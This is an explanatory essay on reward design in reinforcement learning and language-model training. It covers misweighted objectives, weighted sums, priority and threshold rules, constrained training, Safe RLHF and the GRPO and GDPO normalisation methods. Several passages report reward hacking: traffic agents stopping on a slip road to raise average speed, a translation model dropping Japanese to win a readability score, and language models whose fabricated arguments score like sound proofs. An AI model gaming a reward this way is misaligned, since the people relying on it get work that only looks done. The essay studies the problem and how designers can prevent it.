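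A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent becomes thirsty ten steps after it last drank, which is the average. It walks to the food for nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for one step at 1, and walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. The trip earns 2.7 + 1 − 9 = −5.3. Standing at the water for the same 19 steps earns 19 × 0.3 = 5.7, so the agent never eats, even though eating was the goal.

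Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. Even one who warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for it, and that function failed when the food and water were far apart. The study used only one small task, so the percentages may not carry over to others. But the driving rewards have a similar problem. A weight of 10 on collisions can count for less than a weight of 1 on speed, because the car collects the speed reward ten times a second and the collision penalty only once.

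The mistake also mixes up means and ends. Not being thirsty is useful because it lets the agent eat later, and a reward for it counts that future benefit as if it were a benefit in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes this mathematically as a blend:

blended reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

The value of a situation is the total reward the best policy could expect from then on, and β is the degree to which reward and value are confused. The paper gives a simple example where even a small β leads to behaviour that scores very badly on the true reward. A designer therefore can't assume that a small bonus for a useful intermediate step is harmless. The safe forms of reward shaping avoid this problem because their bonuses cancel out over an episode.

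### Wrong weights and missing objectives

A reward can have all the right objectives but the wrong weights, or it can omit or replace an objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, with examples of both kinds of fault. They trained systems of different sizes on each reward and measured the results by the reward they cared about, which they call the true reward.

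| Task | Fault | Type | Did the true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weight | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Replaced objective | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Narrowed scope | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Wrong weight | No |
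| Covid policy | Ignores political cost | Missing objective | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No |
| Atari game | Survival without shooting replaces points | Replaced objective | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Replaced objective | Yes |

Four of the nine faults were wrong weights, which Pan and colleagues call misweightings. Only one of these, the misweighting for lane changes, did harm as the models grew, compared with four of the other five faults. The Atari misweighting did no harm with larger models, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

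Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the traffic objective rewarded average speed, which seems a reasonable substitute for short commutes. The trained system controls some of the cars joining a motorway. Smaller models learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to other traffic, while larger models learned to stop on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

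Nine hand-built examples can't show that designers should worry about the list of objectives and relax about the weights. If the type of fault made no difference, one or none of the five harmful cases would fall among the four misweightings by chance about one time in six. For a separate benchmark, Pan and colleagues also labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic. They labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic for one traffic misweighting and 9 of 12 for the other. Those labels were relative to how other policies scored, but they make it harder to treat misweighting as mild.

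The four-policy task explains the difference better. A wrong weight does harm only if it crosses a threshold and so changes which policy is selected. If the right weight on the first objective is 0.5, any weight between 4/11 and 2/3 still selects the best policy, D. A weight of 0.7 selects A, which scores 5 under the right weights, while D scores 6.5.

Leaving out an objective gives it a weight of zero, which is why the policy with returns of (10.1, −1000) could beat A. With both objectives included, that policy beats A only if the first weight is more than 10,000 times the second, so even a badly underestimated second weight would be enough to prevent this.

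But designers do get weights wrong by factors of thousands. Nearly all the driving rewards included collisions, yet the −100 penalty in the worked example is 5,000 times too small for a standard of 500,000 km. An error that large in the weight on a rare, terrible outcome may do as much harm as leaving the outcome out of the reward.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested many more cases on small artificial tasks. They blended a true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions, and optimised the blend more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. They explain the fall with the same kind of threshold. Once the blend is far enough from the true reward, strong optimisation switches to a different policy. The 19.3% excludes cases where the true return levelled off at a poor value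 without falling, so the blends in the other 80% were not necessarily good rewards.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking in language models mainly to what the reward fails to capture. They argue that training compresses many human aims into a few simple scores, so that very different answers, such as a sound proof and a fabricated argument with the right final answer, can get the same score. This hypothesis organises a survey of other people's results and is hard to test as a whole. But if no score in the sum distinguishes the two answers, changing the weights can't make the reward favour the better one.

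Testing on ordinary behaviour may not reveal these faults. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the true reward fell even though it was strongly correlated with the faulty reward. A designer should also compare episodes that a better optimiser might find, including strange ones like the car that stops on the slip road.

### Tests since 2025

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the ranking test into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, and the score measures how consistently the reward puts pairs of episodes in the same order. It is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair is reversed. With no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

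Their example is another driving reward, with 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward matches people's preferences on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

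A perfect score can still be misleading. With a crash return of −100, the gamble is worth 9 − 10 = −1, all six pairs agree, and the score is 1. But on 10 km trips, the same reward breaks even at one collision per 105 km. To reveal this, the set would need a gamble with a much smaller risk, such as one crash in 1,000 trips. The indifference point gives this break-even rate directly, so the newer score doesn't replace it.

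The score helped people choose between rewards. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners saw pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task and picked the one they thought would train the better agent. They were right 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. However, the rankings behind the score came from the task's true measure of success, which real designers rarely have.

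In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues ran a test closer to real design work. They asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a simulated craft must land between two flags. All 11 could see which episodes an expert preferred and what return their own weights gave each episode, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's weights.

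The difference is statistically significant, but with groups this small its size is very uncertain. Even with the score, more than a third of landings missed the pad, and participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The five who did worse had all the returns they needed to run the ranking test by hand, but apparently that wasn't enough without something to add them up.

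No recent survey repeats the one by Knox and colleagues, but some newer driving rewards are simple enough to check. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, after which the car can continue. A car that hits another vehicle once and then reaches the goal earns 0.25, more than the 0 it would earn by staying parked. The paper's aim is reliable driving, although the reward trains agents for simulations, where crashes injure no one.

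*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms count, three arrivals and five collisions with pedestrians add up to 0, the same return as staying parked. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds limits outside the reward, so this doesn't show how the finished system drives, but it does suggest that the system would have to rely mostly on those limits to prevent collisions.

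Design practice also seems to have changed little. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts, but it cites the older studies as evidence. Its proposed procedure, much like the one in decision analysis, sets the weights last by fitting them to people's preferences.

Other designers have changed how a crash affects the reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws the collision penalty at random and ends the drive after a crash if the penalty is in the upper half of its range. The car then loses any reward it could have earned on the rest of the trip, so the crash lowers its total reward by more than the stated penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives any stretch with a collision −5, regardless of the progress made in it. Progress in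 earlier stretches still counts.

*CaRL* (2025) found that a standard algorithm failed to optimise a popular summed driving reward when each update used more data. It mostly abandons the sum, using a single reward for completing the route. Violations either end the drive or multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks it. The new reward trained much better drivers. But if ending the drive is the only penalty for a crash, a car that crashes halfway keeps its reward for the first half and still outscores one that stayed parked.

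## Trade-offs that no weighted sum can select

Someone who likes policy C (8, 3) best cannot get it by adjusting the weight. As w rises, the winner changes from B to D and then directly to A. C scores 3 + 5w. D scores 6 + w, which is more than C at every weight below 0.75, and A scores 10w, which is more than C at every weight above 0.6. These ranges overlap, so at least one of D and A beats C whatever the weight.

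A graph shows why no weight selects C. With the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the straight line from D (7, 6) to A (10, 0) passes through (8, 4), directly above C. That point is a third of the way from D to A, so its score is two-thirds of D's score plus one-third of A's. This average can't exceed the higher of the two scores, so D or A always scores at least as much as (8, 4). At every weight below 1, (8, 4) scores more than C, and at w = 1, A scores highest with 10. If C had returned (8, 4.5), it would lie above the line and score highest at weights between 0.6 and about 0.69.

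The same holds for any number of policies. A weighted sum can select only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge that a string would follow if stretched over the points from above. A policy in a dent below the string can be on the Pareto front, as C is, but a weighted sum will never select it. Researchers call a front with such dents non-convex. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explained the problem geometrically for engineering design, and Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues demonstrated it in reinforcement learning in 2008.

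People can have good reasons to want a policy that no weighted sum can select. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no pair of mineral prices makes it the most profitable.

Whether a dent matters also depends on whether random choice is acceptable. Running D on two-thirds of episodes and A on the rest gives (8, 4) on average, which is better than C. Roijers and colleagues show that such mixtures of hull policies always match or beat the policies in the dents on average, so nobody needs to search the dents if mixing is allowed. But they mention medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy at random may be wrong.

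### What the weights miss in practice

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, counted how many trade-offs different methods find in two small simulated worlds. In the first, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but the submarine loses a point with every step. The version they used has ten optimal trade-offs, on a front that curves inward between the policies at its two ends.

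They trained a standard algorithm with 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten runs. They did this with both a weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, which measures the distance to an ideal point. They also trained Pareto Q-learning, which keeps every option that no other option dominates instead of combining the objectives.

| Method | Optimal trade-offs found | Hypervolume |
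|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as expected from the geometry. Missing the others barely lowered the hypervolume, a common measure of success in this field. Hypervolume is the area that the solutions cover, measured from a fixed bad outcome, and the two extreme solutions alone cover 97% of the area covered by the full set. A study that reported only hypervolume could therefore make a method look nearly perfect when it had missed every compromise.

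The second world, Four-Room, has three objectives, and its full front is unknown. With 64 weight settings each, the weighted sum found 14 solutions and Chebyshev found 11, according to the paper's text (its table lists 12 and 9). Pareto Q-learning couldn't be run there because it stores a table entry for every situation and action, and Four-Room has too many. Two toy worlds are too few to establish which method is best in general, but the result shows that a rule that can in principle reach the dents in the front may still find fewer solutions than a weighted sum.

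### Distance from an ideal point

The Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point that combines the best return on each objective, which is (10, 10) in the four-policy task. For each policy, it multiplies the shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight and takes the larger result as the policy's score. It then selects the policy with the lowest score. C falls short by 2 and 7, so its score is the larger of 2w and 7(1 − w).

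| w | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 | B |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | D |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | C |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | A |

C now wins at weights between 0.70 and about 0.83, and every policy on the front wins at some weight. But the weights no longer express an exchange rate between the objectives. At w = 0.8, C's larger weighted shortfall is on the first objective, so raising its second return from 3 to 6 wouldn't improve its score. The version that Roijers and colleagues describe adds a very small weighted sum of the shortfalls, so that such improvements are slightly rewarded.

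A person still has to choose the weights, the units and the ideal point. Shah and Jeewa placed the ideal point 4 units beyond the best known value in Deep Sea Treasure and report that the exact distance made little difference. The distance makes a large difference in the four-policy task. With an ideal point of (14, 14), weights between about 0.61 and 0.70 select C, and a weight of 0.8 selects A.

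Chebyshev is also harder to train with. Vamplew and colleagues note in their 2024 overview that it, like other nonlinear rules, has to apply to the total return. The best action can therefore depend on what the system has already collected. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that counts only the smaller of two totals. Suppose the system can choose a final reward of (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4).

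Standard algorithms choose actions from the current situation alone, so they can't make this distinction unless the situation includes the running totals. This may partly explain why Chebyshev missed seven of the ten trade-offs in Deep Sea Treasure. Shah and Jeewa noticed that training runs often found good solutions and then lost them.

Other nonlinear rules favour balance directly. Vamplew and colleagues describe one, known as Nash social welfare, that multiplies the returns together and takes a root. Switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking, as it can with a weighted sum. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set. A and B each have a return of 0 on one objective, so both score 0 however good their other return is.

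### Strict priority and very large weights

A strict priority rule, also called a lexicographic rule, compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Someone has to choose the order of the objectives but doesn't have to set an exchange rate between them. In the four-policy task, the rule selects A if the first objective has priority and B if the second does. Exact ties are rare in most tasks, so the lower-priority objective seldom affects which policy is selected.

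A weighted sum can often imitate this. B has the best second return, and it has the highest weighted sum whenever a unit of the second objective is worth more than 1.75 units of the first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021, and Neufeld (2022) applies it to systems that must follow norms in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. A program checks each action against the norms and penalizes each violation. If an ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the penalty guarantees that the policy with the highest weighted score is ethical and is the best at the ordinary task among the ethical policies.

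The proof works because a finite task has a finite number of policies that always act the same way in the same situation. The most compliant of these therefore beat the rest by some minimum margin, and a large enough weight on compliance makes that margin outweigh any possible gain on the ordinary task.

The guarantee has three limits. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if its expected penalty is as low as possible from every situation, so an ethical policy will still break a norm when every available action breaks one. The theorem also doesn't give the weight, which has to be calculated separately. Finally, it assumes that training finds the best policy, which a very large penalty can prevent, as in the example of the self-driving car that learned never to move.

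The norms also have to be written carefully. In Neufeld's system, an agent that has already failed its main duty gets the same penalty whether or not it does the next best thing. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't change which policies count as ethical, though it does affect a weighted sum, where halving the penalty is the same as halving its weight.

Neufeld tested the approach in a small version of the game Pac-Man, with norms that forbid eating ghosts even though a ghost is worth 200 points. An ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game. An agent trained with a weighted sum and one trained with strict priority learned the same policy and ate 0.14. A monitor that blocked forbidden moves during play reduced this to 0.001, so most of the remaining violations were avoidable. Training had therefore not found the policy that the theorem describes.

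In a larger maze with two ghosts, the weighted-sum agent won 92% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary agent. The strict-priority agent stayed at its starting position, where it couldn't break a norm, because under strict priority the slightest risk of a violation outweighs any number of points. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, expect the same problem in systems with dozens of objectives. Nearly every action will make something worse, so a strict rule that compares each action with doing nothing will usually choose to do nothing.

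Priorities are also easy to specify incorrectly. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on five primary criteria, including feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. The paper calls this lexicographic, but the formula can reverse the priority. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine earns 5. Ranking a few hypothetical ideas by hand, as Knox and colleagues did with driving episodes, would reveal the error.

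### A requirement met on average or every time

A threshold prioritizes an objective only up to a level that is good enough. Suppose the second return must be at least 3. B, C and D meet this requirement, and C has the highest first return of the three, so the threshold selects C.

The person now has to choose a level instead of an exchange rate. Any requirement above 0 and up to 3 selects C, and any above 3 and up to 6 selects D, so the level needn't be exact here. But a threshold is abrupt. With a requirement of 3, a policy with returns of (20, 2.9) would lose to C, although few people would care so much about the missing 0.1. Smith and colleagues also doubt that people can always name a suitable threshold in advance. They prefer smooth curves on which losses count heavily and further gains count less and less.

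The requirement is also ambiguous when a system can choose at random. Suppose it flips a coin before each episode to choose between A and D. Its average returns are (8.5, 3), so it meets the requirement on average and beats C on the first objective. But half of its episodes have a second return of 0.

The right reading depends on what the requirement is for. Suppose the second objective in the reservoir example is water for the fields, and each episode is a year. If farmers can store water, 6 units one year and none the next may be as good as 3 units every year. If they can't, the crops die in the years without water, and the coin flip is much worse than C. A cap on total pollution usually applies to the average, while a drug dose has to be safe for each patient.

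Researchers call the two versions scalarised expected returns, where the rule applies to the averages, and expected scalarised returns, where it applies to each episode before averaging. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, so people who have only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them.

The requirement could also be intermediate, for example that the second return reach 3 in at least 95% of episodes. The system could then run C in 95% of episodes and A in the rest, for an average of 8.1 on the first objective. Mixing D and A in the same proportions would also meet the requirement, but would average only 7.15 because D reduces the first return more than C does.

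These figures assume that each policy gets the same returns in every episode. In a task with random events, C itself might average 3 by getting 6 in some episodes and 0 in others, so a designer who cares about every episode needs to check the spread of returns as well as the average.

### Training with a limit

Constrained training maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit. A common method gives the limited objective a weight, called a multiplier, and changes it during training. For a requirement of at least 3 on average, the score is

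first return + λ · (second return − 3)

where λ is the multiplier. The algorithm trains the policy on this score for a while and then checks the second return. If it is below 3, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is above 3, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below 0.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and each update adds 0.05 × (3 − the second return). A scores higher at first, but its second return is 3 below the requirement, so λ rises by 0.15 at a time until it reaches 0.60. D then scores higher, and its second return of 6 is 3 above the requirement, so λ falls back to 0.45 and A scores higher again. From then on, training alternates between A and D as λ moves back and forth across 0.5.

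At λ = 0.5, A and D tie. A unit of the second objective is then worth half a unit of the first, the same exchange rate as w = 2/3. The algorithm has therefore learned a weight, but a person set the limit that determined it. The multiplier measures how much first return is lost per unit increase in the requirement, not how much anyone values the second objective. Raising the requirement from 3 to 4 reduces the best average first return from 8.5 to 8, a loss of 0.5. Beyond 6, the loss rises to 1.75 per unit, and someone who saw that figure might decide to relax the limit.

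This method can't select C either, because every training step still uses a weighted sum. At λ = 0.5, C scores half a point less than A and D. Using the last policy is also risky. If training stops while A scores highest, the final policy has a second return of 0, even though the average over recent training met the limit. Keeping both A and D and choosing between them at random meets the limit on average. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Feinberg and Shwartz that a single limit never requires more than one random action, which is consistent with the single random choice here.

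The best-known use of this method in language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model is trained to predict their judgements. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit, raising a multiplier on cost when the answers were too harmful.

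People still had to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. The limit also applied to the average over many questions, so very safe answers to some questions could offset harmful answers to others. A user who gets harmful medical advice is not helped by the model's caution with other users. This is the same problem as in the coin-flip example, except that the average is over questions instead of episodes.

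Constrained training has not replaced the weighted sum in language models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews recent training methods and describes the multi-objective ones as combining their rewards in a calibrated weighted sum. One of its examples is Kimi k1.5, which adds an explicitly weighted length reward to the rewards for correct answers and the scores from a learned reward model. The review focuses on general training methods, so constrained training may be more common in work on safety.

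### Whether one reward number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, by which they mean a single number. They accept that an agent may have many goals, but argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of them. In their view, multi-objective learning solves special cases and usually doesn't generalise.

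Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a reward vector with only one entry. They point out that a weighted sum can't reach the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority. They also argue from biology that although evolution selects for reproduction, animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance changes with the animal's condition.

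The first objection is correct about weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the original rewards. Suppose a system receives no reward until the end of an episode, when it receives a reward equal to its first return if its second return is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. A and B get 0, C gets 8 and D gets 7, so this single reward selects C. The system only needs to keep track of its running totals.

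The biological argument has a similar answer. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes single rewards but concedes that having many drives doesn't refute the idea of a single reward. If hunger changes the value of food, a designer can include hunger in the description of the situation and let the reward depend on it.

If the second return must instead average at least 3, the coin flip between A and D is better than D alone, and D alone is better than A because A fails the requirement. But under any single reward, the coin flip's expected score is halfway between the scores of A and D. It can't be higher than both, so no single reward can express this goal.

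Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
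- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

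The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a score for each complete history. The fifth lets that score be divided into rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The average requirement breaks independence. D is better than A, but an equal mix of A and D is better than D alone. Bowling and colleagues give a small example with the same reversal. Strict priority breaks continuity. If safety comes first, a safe but inconvenient outcome is better than a gamble between an equally safe, more convenient outcome and a less safe one, however small the chance of the less safe one, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the certain outcome. The planner who can't compare a faster railway with a beautiful view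 breaks completeness.

Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single reward can represent strict priority for every possible gamble. But Neufeld's theorem shows that in a finite task, a large enough weight can still select the policy that strict priority would choose.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks can't be captured by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. In one example, a system must choose a different action in each of two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it chooses in which situation. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fifth condition and cite later work that solves it by adding information to the description of the situation. Giving the system running totals, as in the reward that selects C, also adds information to that description.

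Bowling and colleagues leave open whether the reward hypothesis is true. Its defenders can argue that preferences that break the conditions are irrational and so aren't proper goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this excludes every goal involving incomparable or incommensurable values, and that designers should know they are excluding them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* gives the example of an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a set limit. Its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with even odds. A single reward could make this policy at most as good as some fixed behaviour.

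Critics of using a single reward have the better case when the goal is to limit an average. A yearly cap on emissions is an ordinary goal, and it would be strange to call a government irrational for setting one. A defender could reply that the cap is only a practical substitute for a price on the damage, which a single reward could include. That is true of some caps, but the reply assumes that somebody knows the price.

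Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards would have practical advantages even if a suitable single reward always existed. Someone would still have to write that single reward, and they think a list of separate ones is usually easier to get right. A system that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one trained only on the total has no record of what contributed to it. Separate rewards also help explain a bad decision, because they can show what the system gave up and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

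## Making training follow the stated weights

A designer can choose weights that express the right trade-off and still get a system that follows a different one, because most learning algorithms rescale the weighted rewards before using them. This rescaling can cancel a weight or change its effect.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, is a common way to train language models on several rewards. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, typically between 4 and 16. A program scores each answer and adds up its weighted rewards. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

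advantage = (answer's total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

The standard deviation measures how far the totals typically lie from their average. Dividing by it keeps the advantages at a similar size whether the rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.

Liu and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation can give an answer that earns two rewards the same advantage as an answer that earns one. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

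A weight can cancel out in the same way. If the answers in a group differ only in format, the weight on format multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. Weights still matter when the answers differ on several rewards, because they determine which answers have the higher totals. GRPO therefore ranks the answers to each question according to the weights, but it doesn't preserve how the size of the differences varies between questions.

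Some developers, including DeepSeek in its V3.2 model, leave out the division, so the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) give different advantages. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a model learning to call software tools, the model produced the required format 0% of the time across five runs, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. A possible reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The division had amplified the format reward in groups where only format differed, and without it that reward may have been too weak to learn from.

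Ordinary GRPO can also neglect a reward that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20 and training mostly follows the first reward.

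In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One of the models learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example, its output was a shortened version of the English sentence, which earned a readability score of 0.99. A language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

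### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by normalising each reward separately before adding them, which raised the preference rate to 69%. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the same step. For each reward, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. Finally, it rescales the sum across the whole batch of questions so that the updates don't grow as designers add rewards.

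Before that final rescaling, an answer now gets 0.71 if it beats another on one reward and 1.41 if it beats it on both. Changing units also no longer matters. Suppose the four policies were four answers to one question, with equal weights on the objectives. GRPO would favour D if the second objective were measured in centimetres and B if it were measured in millimetres. GDPO would favour D in both cases, because changing the units multiplies the second reward and its standard deviation by the same factor.

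Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The mathematics models had one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). AIME, in the table, is a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

| Model and test | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
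| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over length | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over length | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME | Accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over length | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The AIME results are the most favorable to GDPO. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four, by up to 0.9 percentage points. It broke the length limit less often in all fifteen. On programming tasks with three rewards, GDPO passed slightly fewer test cases than GRPO on two of four benchmarks, but produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four.

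Other groups' results vary more. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained programming models of four sizes. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on average at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. In tool-calling tests by He and colleagues, GDPO did better than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but worse with a 3-billion-parameter one, scoring 35.6% to GRPO's 36.3%.

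The difference was much larger in *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on training models to describe images. The rewards covered correctness, completeness and quality of language. Training raised the model's score for correctness and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0 with separate normalisation, but lowered it to 38.0 with ordinary GRPO.

Hu and colleagues propose keeping the weighted total and dividing it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, not on their spreads. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so the stated weights keep their ratios. In their own tests, this method had the best average at all four model sizes.

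### When lowering a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the weights control the trade-off. They trained DeepSeek-R1 7B with a weight of 1 on correctness and a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on length. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

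They conclude that adjusting weights doesn't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Here, the easier reward was for meeting the length limit. In a run with a smaller model, almost every answer met the limit within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell.

However, the thresholds in the four-policy task suggest another explanation, that short answers really did score higher on the weighted sum. Before training, 55.4% of the 7B model's AIME answers were correct and 85.6% exceeded the length limit. After training with GDPO and equal weights, 53.1% were correct and 0.2% exceeded the limit. Losing 2.3 points of accuracy and gaining 85.4 points of compliance raises the weighted sum whenever the length weight is more than about 0.03 times the accuracy weight. A designer who considers that a bad trade needs a much smaller length weight or a different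 reward.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that the model received the length reward only when its answer was correct. With the original rewards and equal weights, a short wrong answer scored 1, the same as a long correct one. On a problem the model could rarely solve, writing less was the easiest way to get any reward. Under the new rule, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2.

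| DeepSeek-R1 7B on AIME | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over length | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
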